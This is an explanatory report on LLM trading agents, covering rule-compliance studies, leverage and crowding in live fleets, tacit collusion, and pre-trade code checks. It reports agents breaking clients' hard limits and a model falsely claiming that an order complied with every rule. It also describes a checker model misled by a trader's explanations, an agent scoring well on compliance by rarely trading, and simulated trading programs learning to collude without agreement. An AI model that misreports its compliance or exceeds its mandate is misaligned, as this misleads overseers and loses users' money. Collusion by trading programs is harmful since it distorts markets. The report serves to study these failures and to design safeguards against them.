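A user may set Trading Activity to 1, the lowest level, but write "trade constantly." In Terminal Pro, agents at the lowest setting traded on 3.95% of runs when the text was insistent, compared with 1.51% when it wasn't. At one run every five minutes, that is about 11 trades a day instead of four. Barton and colleagues conclude that the setting limited the text's effect, because 3.95% is still far below the rates at high activity levels. In DXAP, however, they found that agents traded far more often than the frequency setting called for when the text demanded it.

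The Terminal Pro result is compatible with the laboratory's first paper, even though that paper explains that high-priority text could override the settings. The first paper describes which instruction should take precedence when the agent considers a particular trade, while the second describes how often agents traded overall. High-priority text overrode the settings only when it called for an immediate or triggered action. "Buy now" is finished after one trade, and "sell if it falls 20%" may never apply. Between such events, the template instructed the agent to trade according to its settings. "Trade constantly" names neither a trade nor a trigger, so it wouldn't qualify for the override even with high priority.

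This doesn't explain everything, because medium-priority text also ranked above the settings. Other parts of the template probably reduced trading too, including the waiting periods between trades in the same token and the instruction to avoid round trips without a new reason. Agents also may not have followed the order of precedence perfectly, since it was only text in the prompt. A breakdown of the rates by priority would show how much each of these mattered, but none was published.

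Barton and colleagues point out that users see a setting of 1 out of 5 as a commitment. In both fleets, however, text could at least partly override the setting. A user who wants no more than four trades a day needs code that counts the trades and rejects the fifth.

### Concrete instructions and profit

In the laboratory's first paper, users who gave concrete instructions finished in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to "outperform" or pick winners. A user finished in profit if their vault was worth more at the end, after fees, than the amount they had invested.

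Rewriting a vague strategy would not necessarily make it four times as likely to profit. The two groups of users may differ in experience, and some users may have written specific instructions only after they had made a profit. A user whose token has doubled has more reason to write "sell half if it drops 10%" than a user who has already lost most of their money and has little left to protect.

The falling market also matters, because when the median vault is losing half its value, almost any instruction that makes the agent sell early will look good. In a rising market, the same instruction could make the agent sell too soon.

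In the tournament, vaults with mostly Chinese strategies were profitable more often than vaults with mostly English ones. The model came from a Chinese company and may have understood Chinese better, but users who wrote in Chinese also differed from those who wrote in English in how active they were and how specific their strategies were. Barton and colleagues don't treat language as the cause, and the same caution applies to concrete wording.

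Of the 87 owners who never used the chat and configured their agents only through the settings and strategy forms, 41% (about 36 people) made a profit, the highest share of any group. Across the whole tournament, 16.2% of vaults made a profit. This difference is a reason to test structured forms against chat, but it doesn't show that forms are more profitable, because the group is small and its members chose how to configure their agents.

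### Five models and three levels of rules

Almost all of this evidence comes from one laboratory, and most of it comes from Qwen models. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026) tested five models from different companies on the same rules. Each agent began with $10,000 in simulated money and traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks at live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026, making decisions every four hours.

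The rules had three levels, and the agents had to satisfy higher levels first:

1. **System rules** capped leverage at five and any single order at 20% of the account. They also required a minimum level of margin and a halt to trading after a 5% loss in a day.
2. **Client rules** included a maximum of 15% of the account in any one asset and at least 10% in cash.
3. **Client preferences** covered six softer wishes, such as avoiding quick reversals, very small trades and long periods of inactivity.

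The first two levels were hard rules, which the agents were not allowed to break. But the agents did break client rules, so in practice those rules were soft guidance. A program checked every decision round, and the hard-rule pass rate is the share of rounds that satisfied all the hard rules. Another model graded how well each agent explained its compliance.

| Model | Return | Largest drawdown | Hard-rule pass rate | Explanation score (0 to 1) |
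|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.5% | 4.9% | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 0.877 | 0.623 |
| Grok-4.20 | 3.1% | 5.2% | 0.834 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.613 | 0.511 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 made almost the same return, but GPT-5.4 failed the hard-rule check in nearly a third of its rounds, or about twice a day, compared with an eighth for DeepSeek. A user couldn't have seen this difference from the account balance alone. Gemini followed the rules best and came fourth in returns. Each model traded only one account for 30 days, so the returns mostly reflect what happened that month and don't show that breaking the rules is more profitable than following them.

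The limit of 15% per asset caused the most trouble. GPT-5.4 broke it 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times. Both models usually took the rule into account but got the arithmetic wrong. On 5 May, SOL, a cryptocurrency, made up about 13.66% of GPT-5.4's account, and the agent concluded that buying another $600 would keep it below 15%. The account was worth roughly $10,000, so the purchase added nearly six percentage points and brought the holding to 19.44%, according to the checker. Two hours later, the agent ordered $900 more, which took the holding to 28.04%.

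Like the DX agents that read "up to 33%" as a target, Qwen3-Max treated a 15% cap as a target. It put exactly 15% of its account into ETH, so a small price rise was enough to push the holding over the cap. The rules may have encouraged this. One preference was to keep 30% to 70% of holdings in smart-contract platforms, and it named ETH and SOL. An agent that held only those two could reach the 30% minimum only by keeping each close to its 15% cap.

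Some of the preferences also conflicted. An agent was supposed to spread any position change above 10% of the account over several rounds, but also to avoid trades below 10%, so it couldn't open a 12% position without going against one of them. The prompt also described profit as the agent's "primary mission." A low score therefore doesn't always mean the model misunderstood a clear instruction. A round can also count as a failure in the pass rate because prices had already moved a holding past its limit, even if the agent then corrected it.

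The quality of an agent's explanation was poor evidence of whether it had followed the rules. In one round, DeepSeek followed every rule without mentioning any of them. In another, it listed the rules correctly but sold $61.88 of ETH and $96.76 of SOL because it said both were over the limit, when the checker found that neither was.

Zhao and colleagues also gave some agents a memory for trading lessons, and the results were more encouraging than DXAP's. With memory, all five models had smaller losses in their worst periods, though three earned lower returns. Qwen3-Max made 0.33% with memory and 6.83% without. It had saved cautious rules about waiting with losing positions and trimming winners, and it kept following them while the version without memory bought SOL during a strong rise. The user hadn't written these rules, but they affected the agent's trades as if they were part of the mandate.

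### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all five of those. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in a simulated market on 29 and 30 September. In each session, a model had $100,000 and 30 decisions over ten days under one of five sets of market rules, such as a ban on selling shares bought the same day. Code rejected any order that broke a rule or that the account couldn't support. The average rejection rate was 8.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% for Claude Fable and 18.9% for Kimi K3.

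GPT-6 Astra leads partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions. Each of those sessions counted as a rejection rate of zero, so an agent can get a good compliance score by rarely trading. If sessions without orders were excluded, GPT-6 Astra's average rejection rate would be about 15.5%, and Claude Fable's would be about 13%.

These figures show that current models still submit a substantial number of orders that their instructions or accounts don't allow. Some of the errors were unavoidable because the standard prompt left out details such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. When Luo and colleagues supplied the missing details, the rates were similar, at 7.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable. The figures cover market rules, not strategies written by users. They also can't show how much models have improved since LiveMACE, which counted failed rounds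 instead of rejected orders and used different rules.

The tone of the instructions also seemed to matter. GPT-6 Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% when the prompt described an aggressive trader and 3.2% when it described a conservative one. The other two models showed the same pattern. The price histories differed between the two groups, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. Users who ask for aggressive trading can still expect the agent to try to cross their limits more often.

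In one clear example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model in the study, recognised a rule but didn't apply it. It noted that a stock had risen 15.4%, well beyond the market's 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and claimed that the order complied with every rule.

A trader's explanations can mislead a model that checks its orders. Claude Fable wrongly approved eight of 128 rejected orders, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanations. When explicitly told to check the orders against the rules, it approved only two. The explanations had no clear effect on the other models.

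Letting code do the arithmetic is safer. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) gave models a portfolio and a mandate and asked which limits the portfolio broke. The average score was 0.597 out of 1 without help and 0.775 with written procedures and tested programs. These were mostly older models. Even with help they made many mistakes, partly because a model still has to choose the right program and give it the right inputs, which a pre-trade check doesn't depend on it to do.

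Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*. They studied 2,627 positions, mostly simulated, from four agents built by their own company, Hygentra. They found that 97.5% of total losses stayed within the stop levels set when the positions opened. They also found that the agents kept to a limit of five open positions in 23 of 24 runs, and that even the agent that lost money followed its rules.

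But Hygentra's models only proposed trades and stop levels, while a separate engine carried out the entries and exits. The company also wrote the strategies, so the agents didn't have to interpret a customer's words. The results mainly show that code can apply a stop reliably once the stop is a number. The code also has to be switched on, and from 13 to 25 August a configuration flag disabled the engine's automatic exits, so it no longer closed positions at their stops.

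## How live agents sized, exited and crowded their trades

An agent can also lose a lot of its user's money while doing what the user asked. In DX Research Group's two live fleets, the clearest example was leverage. DXAP's agents largely used the leverage their users had configured, and used as much in volatile markets as in calm ones.

### Leverage that ignored the market

Barton and colleagues found that each step up DXAP's five-level risk setting was associated with 0.425x more leverage on average, so the lowest and highest settings differed by only 1.7x. The fleet's median leverage was 5x. If an agent at level 3 used 5x, the same slope would imply about 4.2x for an agent at level 1. A user who picks the lowest risk level probably doesn't expect to hold more than $4,000 of a crypto contract for every $1,000 put up.

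Users could also name a leverage in their strategy text, and agents given a higher figure generally used more leverage. The rank correlation between stated and actual leverage was 0.836, where 1 means that both rank the agents in the same order. The figures themselves may not have matched, since agents that always used half the stated leverage would also produce a correlation of 1. Nothing else the laboratory measured, including market conditions and recent profits, had a comparable effect on size.

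Market conditions should have affected the trades. For each of 6,400 positions that closed between 8 June and 24 July, the laboratory measured volatility (how much the price had been moving) as the standard deviation of the previous 24 hourly returns. It then sorted the positions by volatility into six equal groups.

| Market at entry | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
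|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest sixth | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Volatility rose 5.7-fold from the first group to the last, but median leverage didn't change, and positions tended to be larger in more volatile markets. The liquidation rate rose sharply from the first group to the third, then stayed roughly level, while the median return worsened with each group. Liquidations don't fully explain this decline, because the median return still fell from −0.09% to −0.54% when the laboratory excluded every liquidated position.

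Suppose a user puts up $1,000 and writes "use 5x leverage," so the agent opens a $5,000 position. A typical hourly price move changes the position's value by about $15 in the calmest group of markets and about $88 in the most volatile. If each hour's move is independent of the last, a typical daily move is about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile. Under DXAP's simulated rules, liquidation came after a price fall of about 19.7%, which equals 13 typical daily moves in the calmest group and little more than two in the most volatile.

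The agent followed the instruction exactly in both markets. The user specified a ratio between the position and the money behind it, but probably cared about how much they could lose by the next morning, which the ratio doesn't determine. To keep the typical hourly swing at $15 in the most volatile group, the agent would have needed to cut its leverage to about 0.9x. The user could not have learned this from a week of safe trading at 5x in a calm contract. Cash accounts have a milder version of the same problem, because $333 in an electricity company and $333 in a small chip designer both satisfy "never more than a third in one name."

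The laboratory tried to fix this by changing the prompt to require the model to calculate how far the price was from liquidation before it opened a position. Agents did so in only 45% of entries, and their position sizes didn't change. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Stating the distance surely didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think that agents tended to state it when they were about to trade aggressively.

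### One combination of settings

Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the gross loss (the sum of losses on all losing positions, before subtracting any gains). A user could therefore see an agent make dozens of small, unremarkable trades before a single liquidation caused most of its total losses.

Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed momentum strategies, which buy whatever has been rising, and had the trading frequency slider at 5. This combination covered about 11% of all positions. Roughly 18% of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of the rest. When the laboratory compared positions from the same days, to allow for bad days in the market, the odds of liquidation were still about 22 times higher. The combination included 70 agents, so a single broken agent doesn't explain the 128 liquidations.

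Momentum alone doesn't seem to explain the liquidations, since none of the fleet's 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings ended in one. But users chose their own settings, and those who wanted constant momentum trading may also have asked for more leverage, so lowering the frequency might not have made their accounts safe.

A user would have had trouble seeing this danger during setup, because the frequency slider isn't labelled as a risk control and buying what is rising sounds like an ordinary strategy. The laboratory could see the pattern only by looking across thousands of positions, which no individual user can do. The company running the agents can, and it could warn anyone who chooses a combination with a similar record.

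### A list with three places

The choice of what to buy also depended on a list that DXAP's software, not the user, gave each agent. It contained nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the most trading. Agents opened 46.5% of their positions in these contracts, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice.

That difference doesn't prove the list caused the choices, because a momentum agent looks for big gainers anyway, and the list consists of big gainers. To separate these explanations, the laboratory used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off. The third-biggest gainer made the list and the fourth-biggest didn't, even though the two might be up 6.1% and 6.0%. If agents were choosing on market data alone, their interest should decline smoothly from one rank to the next, with no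 extra drop after third place.

Agents opened 290 positions in third-placed gainers, the last on the list, and 160 in fourth-placed ones. The laboratory estimated that being on the list made a contract 1.75 times as likely to be an agent's choice, with a plausible range of 1.49 to 2.06. Barton and colleagues call this the only clean causal result in their record. Most of their other comparisons could be explained by unknown differences in who made the choices, but this one avoids that problem because neither users nor agents decided where the list ended.

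Even a small design choice, such as the length of a list, can change what every agent on the platform tends to buy. A company that extended the list to five places, or sorted it differently, would redirect its customers' money without changing the model, the prompt's instructions or anyone's strategy. It should test a change to the display as carefully as a change to the model. The direct cost in DXAP was small. Barton and colleagues estimated it at between nothing and $17,000 for the whole fleet, depending on their assumptions. A user can limit the effect by approving a fixed set of assets, since the list can then only influence which of those the agent buys.

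The list of gainers reinforced agents' habit of trading in the direction of recent price moves, which wasn't profitable. Agents bought contracts that had risen more than 0.75% in the past hour about two and a half times as often as would be expected from how common such contracts were. On average, the price had moved 1.37% in the agent's chosen direction in the four hours before entry. In the next four hours it moved 0.07% the other way, too little to distinguish from zero.

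### Gains that agents did not keep

In 43.2% of the 6,400 positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours. With fivefold leverage, a 3% move is a gain of $150 on $1,000. Yet 49.3% of these positions (about 1,360) closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept at least half of their best gain.

The comparison is somewhat harsh because it measures each position against a peak that is only visible afterwards. The median DXAP position in mid-August also lasted only about two hours, so if the 24 hours continued after an agent sold, some of these gains came too late for it to take. Still, human traders also commonly complain about positions that were 3% ahead and closed at a loss, and the usual remedy is to decide on the exit before entering. In the laboratory's replays, fixed exit orders attached at entry kept more of the gains, but not enough to make the fleet profitable.

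Positions that agents held for more than a day had a median return of 0.23% on the account, compared with −0.15% for those closed within an hour. Positions that go wrong quickly are more likely to close early, which keeps many failures out of the long-held group, so the difference doesn't show that agents should hold positions for longer.

### What the fleets earned

Over four days ending on 15 August, 41% of DXAP's completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on Hyperliquid with accounts between $1,000 and $100,000. Both groups held positions for about two hours. Over a week, 15% of active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the retail accounts.

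The gap in winning trades is weaker evidence than it looks. DXAP's figure comes from 353 trades, which would give a margin of error of about five percentage points if each trade were independent. But trades on the same day share the same market, and Barton and colleagues warn that margins calculated this way are about 2.5 times too narrow in their data. The same correction here would give a margin of about 13 points, which is wider than the gap. The agents also bet on rising prices in 78% of their entries, against about 60% for the retail traders, so a few days of falling prices would hurt them more. On the other hand, the agents' trades were mostly simulated, without slippage, which gave them an advantage.

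Luck is less likely to explain the results over the longer record. Between 8 June and 26 July the fleet lost $217,000, with all trades restated at the same fee, and it would have lost $148,000 without fees. On 12 July, no user was ahead. A stronger model might not have changed these results. The laboratory replayed 416 saved situations with three models, including Claude Fable 5, and could not measure any difference in the quality of their decisions.

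Terminal Pro's users also did badly, with a median return of 0.492 times the deposit and only 16.2% of vaults in profit. But in total, users withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited (4,589 of 4,984), which seems much better.

Both figures can be right because the median counts every vault equally, while the 92% gives more weight to vaults with larger deposits. For example, nine users might each deposit 1 ETH and withdraw 0.492 ETH, while a tenth deposits 48 ETH, never trades and withdraws it all. Together they would withdraw about 52.4 of the 57 ETH they deposited, or 92%, although nine of the ten lost about half their money. In Terminal Pro, deposits that never bought a token could raise the overall percentage in the same way.

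Money could also move between vaults. If one agent buys a token early and sells it after hundreds of others have pushed up the price, the ETH those others spent can end up in the first user's withdrawal, where it still counts towards the 92%. The 16.2% and the median are useful for judging how likely a new user was to get their money back, but the total isn't.

### Buying and selling together

On 1 March, 1,544 of Terminal Pro's 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. The agents couldn't message each other, but they all ran the same model on the same market data, and every purchase raised the price and trading volume that the next agents saw.

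Agents also sold in waves. In the largest, they made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. An agent that ran every five minutes could find about 30 new sales in the data each time.

Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades over the 21 days, defining a cascade as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. That threshold is fairly low for a fleet of that size. If the fleet's roughly 300,000 blockchain actions were all trades, half of them sales, and spread evenly over time and across the 12 tokens, each token would have had about four sales every ten minutes. Many of the cascades may just have been busy periods, and the FEET and POOPCOIN episodes are much better evidence of crowding than the total.

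The laboratory's main evidence against crowding is that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same token. But this would include a window with 99 sellers and one buyer. At the average rate of trading, agents that bought and sold at random would have made about 87% of their trades in windows with both buying and selling. The 92.9% figure rules out all agents always trading in the same direction, but not waves in which nearly all of them do.

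The vaults' holdings also became more alike during the tournament. For an average pair of vaults, the share of their combined tokens that both held rose from 30% to 47%. Some of that increase was unavoidable because the tournament kept eliminating tokens, which left fewer to choose from.

Barton and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the crowding came from the shared model. People trading memecoins also rush into whatever is rising, and laboratory evidence on whether language models herd is mixed. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with language models. The models relied mostly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people did, although some changes to the experiment could make them herd. Terminal Pro's agents had little private information. Apart from their users' strategies and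 their own holdings, they all saw the same market data, so they could crowd into FEET without imitating each other.

No one has good measurements yet of how much live agents herd in ordinary markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

### Why a cap on each account is not enough

Suppose every $1,000 of selling lowers the price of a thinly traded token by 0.1%, and each user has capped their holding at $333. An agent that sells a full $333 holding lowers the price by about 0.03%, too little to notice. If 300 agents do the same within a few minutes, they sell about $100,000 and lower the price by about 10%, so the last to sell gets about 10% less than the first. Every agent has kept to its cap, and the caps wouldn't block any of these sales, because selling reduces a holding.

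Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* They first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares in a range of market conditions. With no news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall. They then put hundreds of simulated agents with these habits into a market for a single stock worth $100 a share, alongside traders who bought whenever the price fell below that value.

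A large outside sale, modelled on the US flash crash of 2010, lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 13.8%. When there were 400 of them it reached 17.3%, and doubling that number to 800 made it 23.7%. The price soon recovered, but by then many of the agents had sold. Users of the 400 agents ended 6.9% behind investors who had kept their shares. Luna's agents didn't deepen the fall.

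Putting a stop-loss on every account made the price fall much further. When each agent's shares were automatically offered for sale after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because the first sales pushed other accounts past the 3% limit, which triggered more sales. Xia and colleagues had listed simultaneous stop-loss exits as a plausible risk of agents built on similar models. When the limit stopped the agent from trading but didn't put its shares up for sale, the outside sale lowered the price by the original 9.2%.

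A stop-loss can protect one account but be dangerous when thousands of accounts have the same one. Halting the agent isn't always safer for the individual either. The simulated share recovered because its true value hadn't changed, whereas a real company can go bankrupt. Halting also doesn't prevent liquidation in a leveraged account.

The simulated market was so thin that selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. The same number of agents would have much less effect on the share price of a heavily traded company. The agents also had no strategies from users, which is the main objection to applying the result to a real platform.

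### Whether different mandates help

Barton and colleagues argue that agents sharing one model can still trade differently, because their settings, holdings and strategies differ. This is clearly at least partly right, since an agent told to hold for a month and one told to sell after any 5% fall will respond differently to such a fall, even if they share a model.

Wang and Saxena tested a version of this argument by giving their agents five investor types, including a day trader, a cautious retiree and a value investor. They also mixed the three models and varied how often agents made decisions. The results below are for the large outside sale with 400 agents. The agents followed DeepSeek's habits except where the models were mixed.

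| Agents in the market | Largest fall in price |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| One prompt, decisions every four minutes | 17.3% |
| Five investor types | 14.1% |
| Three models mixed | 12.8% |
| Each agent on its own cycle of one to ten minutes | 13.3% |
| One prompt, decisions every minute | 35.9% |

Every kind of variety helped, but none removed the agents' effect. Faster decisions doubled the fall in price. Variety did harm with Luna, though. Luna agents had ignored falling prices under the single prompt, but those told to follow momentum sold as prices fell, and 400 Luna agents of mixed types deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.7%. Different mandates spread agents out only if users don't all want similar things, and wanting to "get out if it turns" is very common.

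Agents with different mandates can still share everything else. DXAP's users wrote their own strategies, but their agents all received the same list of nine contracts and opened nearly half of their positions in them.

Using models from different companies may reduce crowding less than expected. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. They then measured how similar the remaining parts were. Stronger models resembled each other more, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs they compared overlap heavily because they are drawn from only seven models, so the trend is less certain than its statistics suggest.

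Their argument about numbers doesn't depend on that trend. If each of N agents has an unexplained part with variance σ², and any two of these parts have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term, because independent errors cancel out, but doesn't change the second, which doesn't contain N. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021, and the floor set by the second term was 0.010. Ten models would bring the total down to about 0.011, and a thousand would barely improve on that.

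Similar behaviour can help a market. When agents all notice that a price is too low and buy, they push it towards its true value. In the same researchers' simulated market, adding agents brought the price closer to its true value as long as their shared information was accurate, but false commentary reversed the benefit.

Crowding can still be bad for the agents' owners. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studied a game in which players choose one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. Suppose 75 ordinary players each choose side A 60% of the time, and 25 stronger players each choose side B 80% of the time. On average, the first group gives A a lead of 15 and the second gives B a lead of 15, so the sides balance. With any more strong players, B becomes the crowded side and the strong players start to lose. In a pilot with 11 agents, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro had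 a small and noisy advantage over the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When six of the 11 were Pro, they did worse than the weaker agents. The experiment is tiny, but it gives a reason to doubt that paying for the best model helps once most other customers have it too.

### Collusion without an agreement

Crowding usually hurts the agents involved, but some trading programs have learned to act together in a way that benefits them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that had private information about an asset and learned to trade by trial and error. A speculator who trades aggressively on this information moves the price towards the asset's true value and leaves less profit for all the speculators. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and kept their joint profits above the competitive level without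 agreement or communication.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review, describes two ways trading programs can all learn to hold back from aggressive trading. In the first, each program learns that trading aggressively will provoke the others to do the same, and this threat of punishment deters them all. This works only when prices aren't too efficient and the speculators' information advantage isn't too large. In the second, the programs all learn the same mistaken caution without any threat, and this can persist even in efficient markets.

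Retail agents like those in the DX fleets are unlikely to collude in the first way. The DX agents had no private information about value, and the model learned nothing from one trade to the next beyond what was in its notes. Differences between agents also make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which studies agents that set prices for firms, explains that an agent with worse market data can't reliably tell when another agent has stopped colluding, so it can't credibly threaten to punish that agent.

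Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices have been rising. Retail agents are more likely to be the investors who lose money. DXAP's agents bought that way far more often than chance would predict, and many of their users had asked them to.

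## Limits checked on every order

No single user can prevent crowding, but code between the model and the market can limit how much their own agent loses. Most pre-trade checks need only a line or two of arithmetic. Knowing which losses each check does not prevent is harder, because an agent can lose a lot of money through orders that all pass.

### The checks in sequence

The table shows an order's path from the model to the market, with sample settings for a user who has deposited $1,000 in an account that allows leverage.

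| Step | Sample setting | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | One buy, sell or observe in a fixed format | Output that code can't read | A readable order for the wrong thing |
| Asset and balance | Approved assets, available money | What the agent can buy and how much it can spend | A bad purchase of an approved asset |
| Order size | $200 | The size of one mistake | The same mistake five times |
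| Total exposure | $1,000 across all positions | The money at risk from price moves | Positions that all fall together |
| Leverage | 2x | How far a price can fall before liquidation | How fast that price moves |
| Slippage | 1% | The gap between expected and actual price on one order | Another 1% on the next order |
| Daily trade count | Four | How often the agent pays fees | The loss on each trade |
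| Daily loss | $50 | New risk after a bad start to the day | Positions already open, and another $50 tomorrow |
| Drawdown stop | 20% below the peak | A long run of bad days | A sudden fall well past 20% |
| Submission | A unique number for each order | Duplicate and lost orders | A valid order that fills at a bad price |

US brokers have to run credit and error checks before an order reaches the market, but those don't cover limits from a user's own strategy, and many agent systems add no checks of their own. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 AI systems for trading options. Of the 22 that can place orders, only ten enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model. The broker Webull's agent software included limits on order value and quantity, but the code that validates options orders never applied them. The study relied on public code and documentation,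 so some systems may have checks that their makers haven't described.

A check also depends on the numbers it receives. Zhang reports that AllPath's price feed once returned a previous closing price that wasn't a finite number. In most programming languages, testing whether such a value is above or below a limit returns false, so a rule to sell after a 10% fall would never trigger. AllPath caught the bad value before any rule used it.

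In Terminal Pro, code rejected malformed orders, unapproved tokens, impossible amounts and excessive slippage. Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of submitted transactions settled successfully, but this figure excludes orders the checks rejected. It shows that the system delivered valid orders reliably, but it doesn't measure how often the model proposed invalid ones or whether the trades were good.

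### Fees that no size cap stops

Suppose an agent on Terminal Pro puts its whole balance into a token and then sells it, and does this 20 times while the price stays flat. Each of the 40 trades leaves 97.7% of the money, so a $1,000 deposit shrinks to $1,000 × 0.977^40, or about $394. If the user has allowed trades of up to 100% of the balance, none of these orders breaks the size cap. At one trade every five minutes, the 40 trades take three hours and 20 minutes.

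A smaller cap on trade size only slows the loss. If the agent can trade half its balance at a time, the same 20 round trips leave about $631. A limit of four trades a day works better, since it keeps the first day's fees to about $89 and gives the user ten days to notice the problem before the agent has made all 40 trades. A daily loss limit of $50 that counts fees would stop the agent after its third trade, when it has lost $67. The loss exceeds $50 because the account is down only $45 after the second trade, so the agent can still make a third.

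At DXAP's fee of 5.5 basis points, 40 trades of $1,000 would cost about $22. With leverage of five, the fee on each trade applies to a $5,000 position, so the total rises to about $110. Users would find a dollar cap on daily fees easier to set than any of these limits, because they wouldn't need to know the fee rate or how often the agent trades.

Slippage adds up in the same way. Terminal Pro let users choose a tolerance between 0.1% and 50%. At 50%, an agent could pay $1,000 for about $500 worth of tokens and still pass the check. Even with a 1% tolerance, 40 full-balance trades that each used all of it would cost about a third of the money before fees. But a very tight tolerance makes orders fail whenever the price moves quickly, including orders to exit a position.

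### How far a price can fall before liquidation

A leverage cap limits how close a position is to liquidation, and the distance follows from a short calculation. Take an isolated long position, which is a bet on a rising price backed only by the money assigned to it. The user puts up $1 and the position is worth L dollars, where L is the leverage. If the price falls by a fraction d, the position is worth L(1 − d) and the user's $1 has shrunk to 1 − Ld. The exchange closes the position when the remaining money equals a fraction m of the position's value. This fraction is the maintenance margin rate. At that point:

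1 − Ld = mL(1 − d)

Solving for d gives the fall that triggers liquidation:

d = 1 − (1 − 1/L) / (1 − m)

With L = 5 and m = 0.4%, the rate used in DXAP's simulation, d is 19.7%. With L = 1, d is 100%, because an unleveraged position loses everything only when the price reaches zero.

In DXAP, 19.7% is about 64 standard deviations of the hourly price move in the calmest group of markets and about 11 in the most volatile group.

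A check can allow for this by lowering the leverage cap as volatility rises. One simple rule limits the loss from a typical hourly move to 3% of the money behind the position, so the maximum leverage is 3% divided by the hourly standard deviation. The table applies this rule to DXAP's six groups, with an overall cap of 5x.

| Market | Hourly standard deviation | Distance to liquidation at 5x | Leverage under the rule | Distance under the rule |
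|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 64 hourly moves | 5.0x | 64 hourly moves |
| Second | 0.49% | 40 | 5.0x | 40 |
| Third | 0.70% | 28 | 4.3x | 33 |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 21 | 3.2x | 33 |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 16 | 2.5x | 33 |
| Wildest sixth | 1.75% | 11 | 1.7x | 33 |

The 3% is an illustration, and these distances are too large for a real exchange. At a maintenance rate of 10%, a 5x position closes after a fall of 11.1%, or about six times the typical hourly move in the most volatile group. Volatility over the past day can also be a poor guide to the next hour. If prices followed a bell curve, an 11-standard-deviation move would practically never happen, yet 4.3% of the positions in the most volatile group ended in liquidation. Some of those agents probably used more than 5x leverage, but crypto prices also jump. Barton and colleagues recommend scaling leverage to volatility in the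 code that places orders, but they haven't yet reported a test of it.

Xia and colleagues describe value at risk, a limit that institutions use for a similar purpose. It estimates a loss that the account should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. A $50 limit of this kind doesn't cap the loss on those days. Conditional value at risk estimates the average loss on the worst days, which is closer to what a worried user wants to know, but it is still an estimate.

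For ordinary shares, code can get a similar effect by calculating the order size from the stop. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes STEWARD, a system for trading US stocks that lets a model propose a target of up to 20% of the account. Code then calculates how many shares would lose 0.5% of the account if the price fell to the stop, and buys that number or the model's target, whichever is smaller. On a $1,000 account, 0.5% is $5, so if a share costs $100 and the stop is at $95, the limit is one share. If the stock is more volatile and its stop is at $90, the limit is half a share.

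Barton and colleagues found in DXAP's records that widening the stops in the most volatile quarter of markets made results worse by about 69 basis points per position. A wider stop on a position of the same size means a bigger loss. STEWARD also sets wider stops for volatile stocks, but it avoids this problem by buying fewer shares, so the planned loss stays at $5.

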